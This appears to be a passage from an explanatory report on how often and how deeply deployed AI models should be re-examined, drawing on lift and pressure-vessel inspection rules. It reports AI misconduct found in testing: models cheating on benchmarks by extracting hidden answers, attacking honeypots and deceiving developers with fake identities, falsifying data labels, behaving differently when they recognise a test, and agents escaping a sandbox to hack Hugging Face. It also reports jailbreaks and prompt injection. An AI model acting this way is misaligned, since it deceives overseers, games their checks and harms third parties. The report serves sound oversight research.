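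Those false alarms can be useful to an examiner because they may reveal a change that the last report does not cover, even though they are a nuisance for a customer who only wants to know which model he is paying for.

A match is weaker evidence than a mismatch. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) notes that adversarial testing cannot verify that the model behind a service is the expected one. A provider could also send only a few requests to a cheaper model, or recognise the examiner's prompts and send those to the genuine one, a risk that *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) raises. Until secure hardware is ready, the best approach is probably to combine a signed list of hashes with unannounced comparisons from ordinary customer accounts.

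### Capability, safeguards and conduct

A single test rarely shows what a model can do, how hard it is to misuse, and how it behaves when nobody is trying to misuse it, because each question needs a different set-up. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) separates tests of capability from tests of safeguards, but does not settle how outsiders should test a model's own behaviour.

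Capability tests need a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, since a refusal can look like inability. They also need a stated computing budget. When Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) raised the budget in a hacking test from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes), results improved by up to 59 per cent. They were still improving at the highest budget, so the score was a lower bound on what the model could do.

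The scoring rule can matter even more than the budget. The nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon, which is how long a human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these estimates robust, and it based its judgment that the model was not far beyond its rivals partly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI.

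A scheme should say in advance how to score cheating. It is reasonable to count cheating as failure when testing whether a model can write good software. When testing whether it can hack, breaking into the test's own files is some evidence that it can. In METR's fourth-quarter update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure.

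To test safeguards, the examiner should attack the whole system, as users encounter it, about as hard as a real adversary would. AISI's specialists found a single method that bypassed GPT-5.5's safeguards on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. They then built software that reused the method automatically over long sessions. A test using simple one-line prompts would have supported only a much narrower claim about the safeguards.

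Conduct tests give the model a legitimate task and a chance to overstep. OpenAI added a honeypot, an easier target outside the permitted area, to some very difficult hacking exercises. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on it in 55.4 per cent of runs at the highest reasoning setting, while Astra never did.

Astra looked worse in AISI's test. AISI gave it difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra tried to insert malicious code into other people's software and created fake identities to deceive developers. It misbehaved in 60 of 499 samples when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more clearly. A clean result from one honeypot would have been a poor predictor of AISI's result. A scheme should include several unrelated conduct tests and repeat them with the bank's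 exact wording.

### What each level of access allows

An examiner's conclusions also depend on what the company lets him see. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, divide access to the model into black-box (sending prompts and reading outputs), grey-box (limited access to the internals, and further training) and white-box (full access). They treat a version without safeguards as black-box, because the examiner still only sends prompts and reads outputs. For re-examination, that version is worth separating from the public product, and company records need their own row.

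| Access | What the examiner can do | What the results can support |
|---|---|---|
| Public product only | Send prompts within a customer's usual limits | Certain attacks work, or fail, on the service today |
| Version without safeguards, with its written reasoning | Tell a refusal from inability; switch filters on and off | A lower bound on capability, and an estimate of what each filter contributes |
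| Further training and answer probabilities | Train the model on chosen data; see how likely each answer was | A more reliable estimate of the most the model could do, often from fewer trials |
| Weights and internal activity | Inspect or alter the model's internal states | Evidence of hidden abilities or of test awareness that the model does not voice |
| Internal records | Read incident logs, change histories and the company's own test results | Whether safeguards run everywhere, and what has already gone wrong in use |

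Charnock and colleagues argue that one kind of access does not replace another. An examiner with the full weights cannot tell whether the company runs its filters on every account, and a complete incident log may contain nothing about an ability nobody has discovered. They think companies could already provide the access in the third row. Full white-box access carries a greater risk that somebody will steal the model's design or weights, and as of January 2026 no outside evaluator had tried it on a closed model.

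OpenAI gave METR the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a version without safeguards, the model's raw reasoning and answers to a risk questionnaire. METR still could not rule out that future models would learn to evade OpenAI's monitoring. It said no traditional pre-release test could rule this out, because doing so requires deep access to internal systems.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face hack, since that problem arose much earlier in development. It also proposes testing versions saved during training, because a deceptive model might be easier to catch before it has learned to hide, though whether this is true remains an open question. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November, but Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*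 (2026) says the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

### Days allowed for testing

Under the EU's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators have usually had less time. Most of the figures below come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list that miclchen compiled with Claude Opus 4.6 and spot-checked. The last row comes from OpenAI's report on Astra.

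| Model and release | Evaluator | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | 8 days |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo | 3 days |

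Companies often do not disclose these periods, so the list may not be typical. But the shortest periods limited what evaluators could say. Apollo gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new methods or rerun failed tests.

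All of these evaluations came before release, when each extra day can delay a launch. Companies should find it easier to grant 20 business days for a re-examination, because the model is already deployed. The company would have to keep the examined version available for the whole period, even if it updated the public one.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose the examiner sends the bank's assistant 200 independent requests for help with fraud, and it refuses them all. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for p gives a 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate, which is close to 3/n when n is large. For 200 trials the bound is 1.5 per cent, so an assistant with a perfect score could still help with about one such request in 67.

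The same equation gives the number of trials an examiner needs to catch a rare behaviour. If a behaviour occurs in 0.1 per cent of trials, the examiner needs 2,995 trials for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, because that is the smallest n for which 0.999ⁿ is 5 per cent or less.

Apollo's work on Astra shows why the number of runs matters. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17 per cent. Apollo had used only 100 runs for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was enough because Sol falsified labels in 36 of them. With 100 runs of Astra, Apollo would have had an 84 per cent chance of seeing no falsification. When the prompts explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 runs, which gives an upper bound of 0.015 per cent on the falsification rate in that set-up.

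Re-examination often involves comparing two versions, and this takes more trials than people tend to expect. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference between failure rates p₁ and p₂, with a two-sided test that raises a false alarm 5 per cent of the time, the number of trials for each version is roughly

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

An examiner needs about 1,140 trials of each version to have a good chance of detecting an update that doubles the failure rate from 2 to 4 per cent. With 200 trials of each, the chance is only about one in five.

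The number of tasks needed grows quickly for rarer failures. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with both models, and its monitor flagged serious misconduct 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. The difference is too large to attribute to chance. But if the true rates are close to those, an examiner would need about 30,000 tasks per model to detect the difference reliably, which is hardly practical if people have to read the transcripts.

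A pass mark can allow some failures if the examiner runs more trials. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent, the scheme could require no failures in 299 trials, at most one in 473, or at most two in 628. The examiner has to choose one of these before testing starts. An examiner who starts with 299 trials, sees a failure and then extends the test to 473 gives a bad system a second chance to pass, which lowers the confidence below 95 per cent.

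These formulas assume independent trials that represent the use in question. Two hundred rewordings of one request are closer to one trial than to 200 independent ones, because a weakness in how the assistant handles that request may show up in most of them or in none. Attackers also choose their requests and keep trying. Someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of success, has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Safeguard tests should therefore report the success rate within a given number of attempts. The security company Gray Swan reported results this way when it tested whether instructions hidden in web pages or files could hijack a model. Within 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate was 8.5 per cent against Astra and 27.0 per cent against Sol.

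### When the system recognises the test

More trials do not help if the system behaves differently whenever somebody examines it. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software that recognised official emissions tests from clues such as steering wheel position, speed and how long the engine had been running. The software turned the emission controls fully on for the test, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. An examiner who repeated the laboratory test every six months would have passed the cars every time. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the excess emissions by putting measuring equipment in the cars and driving them on roads.

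Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software that detected emissions tests and reduced emissions during them. The closest AI equivalent is a company that sends an examiner's prompts to a safer model than the one it deploys. But evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, can arise without anyone intending it. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) attributes it to a general ability to reason about circumstances, which models acquire in training because it helps them pursue goals.

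Models already commonly mention in their reasoning that they might be under evaluation. Apollo found that Astra did so in 41.1 per cent of samples at a very high reasoning setting and 50.6 per cent at the highest. GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7 per cent at the lower of those settings. The rates were lower in more realistic tests. When OpenAI replayed its employees' coding tasks, Astra voiced awareness of evaluation in 9.6 per cent of cases and Sol in 2.8 per cent. The rate in the original work, done by several models, was 0.76 per cent.

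Apollo and OpenAI have also measured how awareness of being evaluated affects behaviour, using an older model, o3. Deleting thoughts about being evaluated from the model's reasoning raised covert misbehaviour from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent, and inserting such thoughts lowered it from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. This is good evidence that awareness can make a model look safer than it is, but the effect may be quite different for another model or task, so an examiner can't just double the measured rate to correct for it.

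Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. Astra often considered that AISI's internet might be simulated, and it was sometimes right. If it attacks outsiders only when it correctly believes they are not real, the results are weaker evidence of how it would treat real ones. AISI did not know how far this explained the attacks. It noted that other companies' models had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before exceeding their permitted limits in real incidents.

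Examiners who read only a model's reasoning can miss its awareness of being tested. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview and found unspoken awareness in 6.5 per cent of cases, while the model voiced it in 0.8 per cent. Apollo Research therefore wants outside evaluators to have access to internal activity as well as reasoning, and to any tools the developer uses to suppress a model's sense of being tested. Anthropic used such a tool on Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 and saw some increase in certain kinds of misbehaviour. Altering a model's internal states might also change other things about it, so these results need to be compared with those from the unaltered model.

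Replaying real tasks comes closer to testing a model in actual use. OpenAI took its employees' past work, kept each conversation up to a certain point, and had each model continue from there with simulated tools. When an AI judge tried to pick out the genuine continuation, it chose Astra's simulated one 42.6 per cent of the time; 50 per cent would mean it could not tell them apart. An examiner of a deployed system can use recent customer conversations in the same way, with suitable privacy protection, and can also read records of what the system actually did, which do not exist for an unreleased model.

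Some conduct tests will still produce results that nobody can interpret. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way, because its awareness was high and the testing period was short. A scheme should therefore include "inconclusive" as a possible result alongside pass and fail, and set a level of awareness above which a clean conduct test counts as inconclusive.

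### Repeating old tests or writing new ones

Test questions for an AI model may leak between examinations, so reusing them is less reliable than measuring the same lift rope in the same way every six months. The questions or their answers may enter the training data of a later version, or a model with web access may look them up during the test. OpenAI recommends using private or newly written tasks where possible, and checking whether a model can reproduce details of a task before solving it.

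A leaked capability question makes a model look more able, and so more dangerous, than it is. A leaked attack instead makes the safeguards look better than they are, because the developer can train the model to refuse that attack while similar ones still work. Partly for this reason, OpenAI took half the prompts in its fixed set of attacks on Astra from an attacking model it had not used in training.

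Old tests can also become too easy to be informative. OpenAI dropped two of its tests of hidden instructions because recent models had reached the top of the scale. But when a test is replaced, it is hard to tell whether a different score comes from a change in the system or only from the new test. OpenAI warns that scores in its older reports are generally not comparable with current ones, because its policies, scoring methods and data have changed. Even a fixed set of attacks can distort comparisons. The attacks OpenAI used on Astra were designed to defeat earlier models, so those models were bound to do badly.

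The practical approach is to keep a secret core of tests to repeat at each examination, add new tests each time, and run the new tests on both the old and new versions of the model. When METR expanded its set of tasks and switched testing software, it similarly re-evaluated models under the new setup to keep scores comparable.

Comparing results on the two sets can also reveal a leak. Suppose the old version solves 60 per cent of both sets, while the new version solves 80 per cent of the core and 62 per cent of the fresh tasks. The new version has probably been trained on some of the core tasks, or on very similar ones, and the smaller gain on the fresh tasks is the better estimate of how much it has improved. The examiner needs to run the old version to make this comparison, so the scheme should require the developer to keep each examined version available until the next examination is complete.

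## Setting the interval between examinations

The due date of the next examination determines how long the developer has to keep an examined version. A law can set that date by fixing a period for a whole class of equipment. A competent person can choose a period for one machine and write it into an examination scheme. An engineer can also calculate a period from measurements and estimates of risk.

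### Fixed and chosen periods

Compliance with LOLER's fixed periods of six and twelve months is easy to check. But a hoist on a wet building site wears faster than one in a dry warehouse, so the same period won't suit both. *Safe use of lifting equipment*, the Health and Safety Executive's guidance on LOLER, allows a written scheme to set a shorter or longer period based on the equipment's condition, its surroundings, and the number and weight of its lifts. A longer period needs a rigorous risk assessment. A run of clean examinations can help to justify one if the owner keeps using the equipment in the same way. If the owner can't produce the scheme when an inspector asks for it, the inspector will assume that the fixed periods apply.

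That last rule would suit AI well. A developer with good evidence that its model needs fewer examinations could have it examined less often, but only after writing that evidence down. Until then, the default interval would apply. The companies' present policies use the word "regularly" without setting a default interval.

Pressure systems have no fixed interval between examinations, so the competent person has to choose one. The Health and Safety Executive's *Safety of pressure systems* (2025) lists factors to consider, including the system's history, its current condition, what is known about similar systems, how well the owner maintains the system, and any monitoring while it runs. Intervals from older legislation still serve as a guide. They were usually 14 months for steam plant and 24 to 48 months for compressed-air tanks, or 72 months where there was little corrosion and good maintenance.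 Safety valves and other protective devices need examining at least as often as the plant they protect.

The examiner then writes a date into the report, and nobody may operate the system after that date without another examination. Revising the scheme later does not extend this deadline. The owner can postpone the deadline only once, and only if the delay creates no danger, the examiner agrees in writing, and the owner notifies the regulator before the original date. Under the EU's code of practice, by contrast, the company itself decides whether it can skip a six-monthly update.

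### Half the remaining life

Refineries and chemical plants can calculate the date. Under the American Petroleum Institute's *Pressure Vessel Inspection Code* (2006), known as API 510, an inspector measures the thickness of a vessel's wall at the same places each time, and works out:

corrosion rate = (earlier thickness − latest thickness) / years between the measurements

remaining life = (latest thickness − minimum safe thickness) / corrosion rate

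The next internal inspection must come within half the remaining life or ten years, whichever is sooner. If a wall is 3 mm thicker than the required minimum and loses 0.25 mm a year, it has 12 years left, so the next inspection must come within six.

Setting the interval at half the remaining life allows for error in the corrosion rate. If the wall starts losing 0.5 mm a year the day after the inspection, it will lose its whole 3 mm margin in six years, just as the next inspection falls due. If the rate stays at 0.25 mm a year, the inspector will find 1.5 mm left and set the next interval at three years. As an exception, API 510 allows a vessel with less than four years left to run for its full remaining life, up to two years, before the next inspection. At the steady rate, this vessel's inspections would fall in years 6, 9, 11 and 12.

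An owner can exceed both limits with a risk-based assessment, which weighs how likely the vessel is to fail against how bad the failure would be. If the resulting interval is longer than ten years, an engineer and the inspector must review the assessment at least every ten years.

### The warning period

Corrosion is slow and easy to measure, but other faults leave less time between detection and failure. A crack in a crane hook might be too small to find for years, then detectable for only a few months before the hook breaks. The warning period, which maintenance engineers call the delay time, runs from when an examination could first find a fault to when the fault causes a failure. LOLER requires examinations so that people can detect and remedy deterioration "in good time", which means the warning period must also leave time for the repair.

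If the warning period always lasts W months and an examination every T months finds every detectable fault, the examinations catch all faults when T is at most W, and a fraction W/T of them otherwise. With a warning period of three months and an examination every six, half the faults cause a failure before an examination finds them.

Real examinations also miss faults. If each examination has a 50% chance of finding a given fault, and the warning period is six months, then examining every six months fits one examination into that period and misses half the faults. Examining every two months fits in three, which together miss one fault in eight.

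Warning periods vary too, so delay-time models treat them as random. A common simple version assumes that they follow an exponential distribution with mean m, which makes short warnings more common than long ones. Perfect examinations then catch this fraction of faults:

(m/T) × (1 − e^(−T/m))

If faults give a mean warning of six months, yearly examinations catch 43 per cent of them, six-monthly examinations 63 per cent and three-monthly examinations 79 per cent. Each halving of the interval doubles the number of examinations, but the first raises the share of faults caught by 20 percentage points and the second by only 16.

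The warning period of an AI defect can be very short. If an engineer loosens a filter on a bank's AI assistant on Monday and fraudsters notice on Friday, the warning period is four days, and no affordable examination schedule would reliably catch the fault in that time. The period can also be long, since a model may have a dangerous ability for a year before anyone publishes a prompt that brings it out. Many AI defects also cause harm gradually, as one customer after another loses money. For those, it is more useful to ask how long a defect lasts before somebody finds it.

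### Weighing the cost of examinations against harm

Suppose examiners examine a model every T years, and each examination costs c. Defects arise at an average rate of λ a year, and each does harm worth h a year until somebody finds it. For now, assume that examiners find every defect and the developer fixes each one immediately.

Examinations cost c/T a year. A defect is as likely to arise early in an interval as late, so on average it waits T/2 for the next examination and does hT/2 of harm. With λ defects a year, the total is:

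yearly cost = c/T + λhT/2

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The minimum is where the derivative, −c/T² + λh/2, equals zero:

T = √(2c/λh)

If an examination costs $1 million, one new defect appears every two years (λ = 0.5), and each defect causes $40 million of harm a year, then the interval T is √0.1 years, or about 3.8 months.

| Interval | Examinations per year | Harm per year | Total |
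|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $12.0m | $0.8m | $12.8m |
| 3.8 months | $3.2m | $3.2m | $6.3m |
| 6 months | $2.0m | $5.0m | $7.0m |
| 12 months | $1.0m | $10.0m | $11.0m |

Because of the square root, bad estimates do not change the result much. If the true harm is four times the estimate, the best interval is half as long, and using the original interval raises the total by only a quarter. A default of six months would raise the total about 11 per cent above the optimum here, which seems acceptable because a fixed date prevents disputes about timing.

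If each examination has only an even chance of finding a given defect, the first examination still comes an average of T/2 after the defect appears, but each miss adds another T. Even odds mean one miss on average, so the mean delay is 1.5T. The harm term becomes 1.5λhT, and the optimal interval is √(c/(1.5λh)), or 2.2 months. The total rises to about $11 million a year.

Better examinations may therefore be worth more than frequent ones. On these figures, a $3 million examination that finds everything costs the same overall as a $1 million examination that finds half, and is needed only every 6.6 months. This gives some support to Anthropic's case for fewer, more thorough assessments, if the longer ones do find more.

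### When every examination misses the same defect

The 2.2-month result depends on each examination having an independent chance of finding the defect. Suppose instead that the examiner's methods always find half of all defects and cannot detect the rest. A single examination still finds half the defects on average, so its detection rate is the same in both cases. But examining more often now reduces the harm only from the detectable defects. The harm that examinations can affect falls to λhT/4, and the best interval lengthens to √(4c/λh), or 5.4 months.

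The hidden defects keep doing harm until the system is withdrawn. If the system is in use for two years, these defects last a year on average and cost $10 million a year, however often it is examined. So the same success rate can justify an examination every two months or every five months, depending on why the examiner misses defects.

Repeating an examination on the same version can show whether examiners miss defects mostly by chance. If they do, the second run should find about half of the remaining defects. If it finds none but another team using different methods finds some, the money for extra visits would be better spent on new tests or a different examiner.

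Successive examinations of an AI model may well miss the same faults. A deceptive model that can tell when it is being evaluated could look harmless at every examination (Apollo Research, 2026). Models may also answer differently depending on who is asking. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, describes an experiment in which Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, kept the tasks the same and changed only the identity of the user. The effects were small on average, but models answered supposed AI lab employees more cautiously. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do. An examiner whom models recognise could therefore get more cautious answers at every examination.

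Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, wants to sample models' behavior when the models don't detect that they are being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples of real use don't reveal new problems before they happen. Both points seem right. Sampling can catch a defect that doesn't show up in testing, but only after the defect has started to affect people.

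### Applying the half-life rule to a capability threshold

A model's margin below a danger threshold is a little like spare wall thickness. In this invented example, a developer has decided that a model needs stronger safeguards once it can solve 60 per cent of a set of hacking tasks. The examiner gets it to solve 36 per cent with the best elicitation now available. Six months ago, the best methods of the time got the same weights to 28 per cent. The score is rising by 16 points a year and the margin is 24 points, so the margin should last 18 months, half of which is nine months.

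API 510's exception for short remaining lives would allow the full 18 months, but copying it would be unwise because elicitation does not improve as steadily as steel corrodes. A gain of 59 per cent, the most AISI found from a bigger token budget, would take this model from 36 to 57 per cent as soon as somebody paid for the extra computing. Halving the remaining life protects against a doubling in the rate of improvement but not against a sudden jump, so a jump has to bring the examination forward. Percentage scores are also an uneven scale, because the last few tasks in a set may be much harder than the rest.

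Two other parts of API 510 carry over better. The inspector calculates both a long-term corrosion rate and one based on the two latest readings, then chooses the one that best reflects current conditions. For a new vessel, the inspector can use the rate from similar vessels in similar service. If the inspector has no such data or experience, someone measures the wall after about 1,000 hours of use, or roughly six weeks. An examiner could likewise use the rate from the model's predecessor, or test a new model again six weeks after release.

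The rule also concentrates effort on models whose margin is small. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly considers third-party assessments particularly valuable for models near or past a capability threshold. Once a model has passed the threshold, it has no margin left, so the interval has to depend on how long its safeguards are likely to hold.

### Where the rates would come from

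The cost of an examination is the easiest figure to find. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates $300,000 to $600,000 for an audit of one system lasting a few weeks to a few months, and $1 million or more for a deeper one, but stresses that both figures are very uncertain. An evaluator quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) says that testing responsibly whether a model can exploit unpublished software flaws would mean buying information about such flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Buying information about ten flaws at the higher price would double the cost of a $1 million examination and lengthen the best interval by about 40 per cent.

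The defect rate has to come from records of many similar systems. If examiners have followed several systems for a total of Y system-years and found no new defects, the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate is about 3/Y a year. Six system-years without a defect are therefore consistent with λ = 0.5, the rate in the worked example. A developer with three models would need two years to collect even that much evidence, so examiners would have to pool their findings across companies. These records also understate the true rate, because they count only the defects that examiners found.

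A developer could estimate how often examinations miss defects by planting known defects in a copy of the system, for example by disabling one filter for one type of account, and counting how many the examiner reports. This estimate would probably be too low, because people tend to plant the kinds of defect they already know how to look for.

Harm is the hardest input to estimate. A bank can add up what it refunded to defrauded customers, but nobody has records from which to calculate the chance of a rare disaster. A defect might create a 1 in 250 chance per year of a $10 billion accident, which also averages $40 million a year. If that estimate could be ten times too high or too low, the best interval could be anywhere from 1.2 months to a year. The formula is still useful for comparing two systems or two kinds of examination, but it cannot justify a precise date when the harm is a rare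 disaster.

### Models that last only months

A lift may be in use for decades, but an AI model examined every six months can have a successor before its first examination in service. GPT-6 Astra followed GPT-5.5 after about five months, and Claude Opus 4.6 followed Claude Opus 4.5 after about three.

Under the same assumptions, suppose a model passes a perfect examination at release and will be withdrawn after L years. A single examination in service prevents the most harm if it takes place halfway through that period, with an average benefit of λhL²/4. With the earlier figures, this exceeds the $1 million cost only if the model is in use for more than about 5.4 months. For a model with a shorter life, the money would be better spent at release.

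The relevant date is when a model is withdrawn, since customers may keep using it long after a new one comes out. People may also find more ways to misuse it as they become familiar with it. The calculation also leaves out what examining the old model can reveal about the new one. If both were trained on much of the same data, they may share a defect, and finding it in one can save the examiner months of work on the other.

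A developer with several models in use doesn't have to have them all examined at once. HSE allows staged examination of identical pressure vessels on one site. If four vessels each need examining every five years, the owner can have a different one examined each year, as long as none goes more than five years between examinations. A developer with four models could likewise have a different one examined each quarter. The models aren't identical, so a clean result for one is weak evidence about the others, but an examiner who finds a new kind of defect in one model in March could immediately look for it in the other three.

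Even so, fixed intervals work best for things that change slowly. Brundage and colleagues propose a full assessment of a company's governance and safety culture once or twice a year, a review after events such as a release or a serious incident, and continuous automated monitoring of a deployed system's behaviour. They expect some audit conclusions to become misleading within days or weeks. Each certificate should therefore state the model version, safety settings and other conditions it depends on, and lapse or drop to a lower grade if one of them changes. A British pressure-system report has an expiry date, but it does not lapse automatically if the owner changes the settings the next day.

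### The Hugging Face incident

The strongest recent argument for having examiners present all the time is an incident that happened before release. In July 2026, according to OpenAI's technical report, the company was measuring its models' hacking skills in a closed test environment with some safeguards switched off. The models were running as agents, taking actions over many steps. They broke out of the environment, gained internet access and hacked Hugging Face in an attempt to do better on the test. The main model involved was one OpenAI used only for internal research, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

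*The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor who thinks "rogue" is the wrong word for the agent. He says it had a task and resorted to cheating.

In May, agents used Artifactory, a program that OpenAI ran to store software packages, to pass messages to each other. In early July they compromised it and caused an outage, and later that month they escaped through a separate, previously unknown flaw in it. The first warning sign therefore came about two months before the escape. An examination every six months would have had about a one-in-three chance of falling within that period. To notice the signs, the examiners would also have had to read the logs of internal tests, which an examination of a released product does not normally include.

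The incident is one reason Apollo Research wants outsiders to test models during training. Its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, told Axios, "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm." Apollo Research concedes that developers know far more about their own training than any outsider could. But it thinks that detecting scheming, where a model secretly pursues its own aims, requires other skills, which one outside group could develop and use at several companies. It says this works only if such assessments become normal, because a single cooperative developer would not support the specialists.

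The incident is good evidence that the most dangerous moment can come before release. It is weaker evidence that a permanent examiner would have prevented the break-in, because OpenAI's own staff were there throughout and did not stop it, even after the messages in May and the outage in July. OpenAI also says that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe. If so, the incident is more relevant to unreleased models and internal testing than to how often to re-examine a chatbot already in use.

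A short visit can also achieve a lot if the access is good enough. After the incident, two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days on OpenAI's premises to try to explain how the agents had used an unauthorised message board to coordinate a hack lasting several days (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). But they knew what they were looking for, which an examiner in May would not have known.

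### Visiting or staying

Brundage and colleagues describe four AI Assurance Levels, which rank audits by how much confidence their conclusions deserve. Audits at higher levels need more access and time, and at the top two levels the auditors in effect stay permanently. Brundage and colleagues estimated the readiness dates below in January 2026.

| Level | How long the auditors stay | What they can examine | What they could still miss | Ready | Rough cost |
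|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | One system through its normal interface, in several versions, with some internal information | Abilities that take skill to bring out; any deliberate concealment | Now | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months at least | Several systems in part, internal documents, records and staff | Problems in whatever they did not sample; long-running concealment | Early to mid-2026 | $1m or more |
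| 3, high | Several years | All models in full, and any process or decision | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Perhaps early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuously | Everything, including the hardware, with unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Perhaps late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

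The paper recommends level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a goal for the leading companies to reach soon. Most readers will want to know how recent a finding is as well as how reliable, and the levels give only part of that information. Level 1 conclusions go out of date quickly. A level 2 audit takes months, so the $1 million examination in the worked example, repeated every 3.8 months, would hardly finish before the next one began. The examiners would be there almost continuously.

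A permanent team makes economic sense if its cost plus the remaining harm is less than the same total for repeated visits. Suppose the team costs $5 million a year and finds each defect within a week on average. At the earlier rates, the remaining harm is about $0.4 million a year, which brings the total to $5.4 million, compared with $6.3 million for the best schedule of visits. But if visits cost $300,000 each and were just as thorough, their total would fall to $3.5 million and visits would be the better choice. Neither arrangement helps with a defect that the examiner's methods cannot detect. A permanent team could have more chances to try new methods, though it could also become used to what it sees every day.

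Auditors who stay may also grow too close to the company. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors who have a badge and a desk and enjoy Friday drinks with the staff find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends.

As a compromise, equipment rules let monitoring replace part of an examination for the faults it can detect. Under later wording of API 510, quoted in SAFTENG's *Pressure Vessel Inspection Frequencies*, a vessel needs no internal inspection at half its remaining life if the owner can monitor the thinning from outside, though thickness measurements still follow the half-life rule. An outside inspection can replace an internal one only if other conditions are met, including that the wall is losing less than 0.125 mm a year and that at least five years of the same or similar service have established how corrosive the contents are.

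Automated checks on an AI system could earn the same kind of allowance. For the bank's assistant, a scheme might combine them with visits in this way (the periods are again illustrations):

| Part | Automated check | Full examination |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Daily comparison of the fingerprint | Every six months, or half the margin's remaining life if that is shorter |
| Instructions, tools and access rules | Alert whenever somebody changes them | Every six months |
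| Filters and monitors | Known attacks sent daily from ordinary accounts | Every three months, by people trying new attacks |
| The bank's and developer's safety practices | None | Once a year |

The filters have the shortest interval because attackers can learn to get round them even if nothing else changes. If the examiner finds that a filter has stopped working and the daily check did not detect the failure, the three-month interval is too long. API 510 similarly requires a shorter interval when an inspector finds a relief valve stuck or badly fouled, unless a review shows that the valve will work reliably at the current interval.

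## Updates, drift and new elicitation methods that call for an early examination

If an engineer weakens an AI model's filter, or a forklift hits a wall, the day after an examination, a fixed schedule leaves the change unexamined until the next date. *The Lifting Operations and Lifting Equipment Regulations 1998* therefore also require an examination after exceptional circumstances, which HSE says include damage, long disuse and major modification. The rule covers anything "liable to jeopardise the safety" of the equipment, so it applies even if the owner has found no damage. It also applies to equipment with its own examination scheme, so an owner who has justified a longer interval must still call the examiner after a collision.

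Owners often overlook this rule. Rob Fisher, a director of CFTS, which accredits forklift examiners, says in Warehouse News (2026) that extra examinations get missed because "people assume that their previous inspection covers it". An AI developer could easily make the same assumption, since the events that call for an early examination of a model don't leave visible damage the way a forklift collision can. These events are an update, a change in how the system behaves or what people use it for, and the discovery of a better way to bring out what the model can do.

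### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and four days later began withdrawing it. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes intended to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. One trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main training signal that had limited flattery. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, describes the same problem in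 robots, whose parts can each pass their own checks but fail together because their assumptions don't match.

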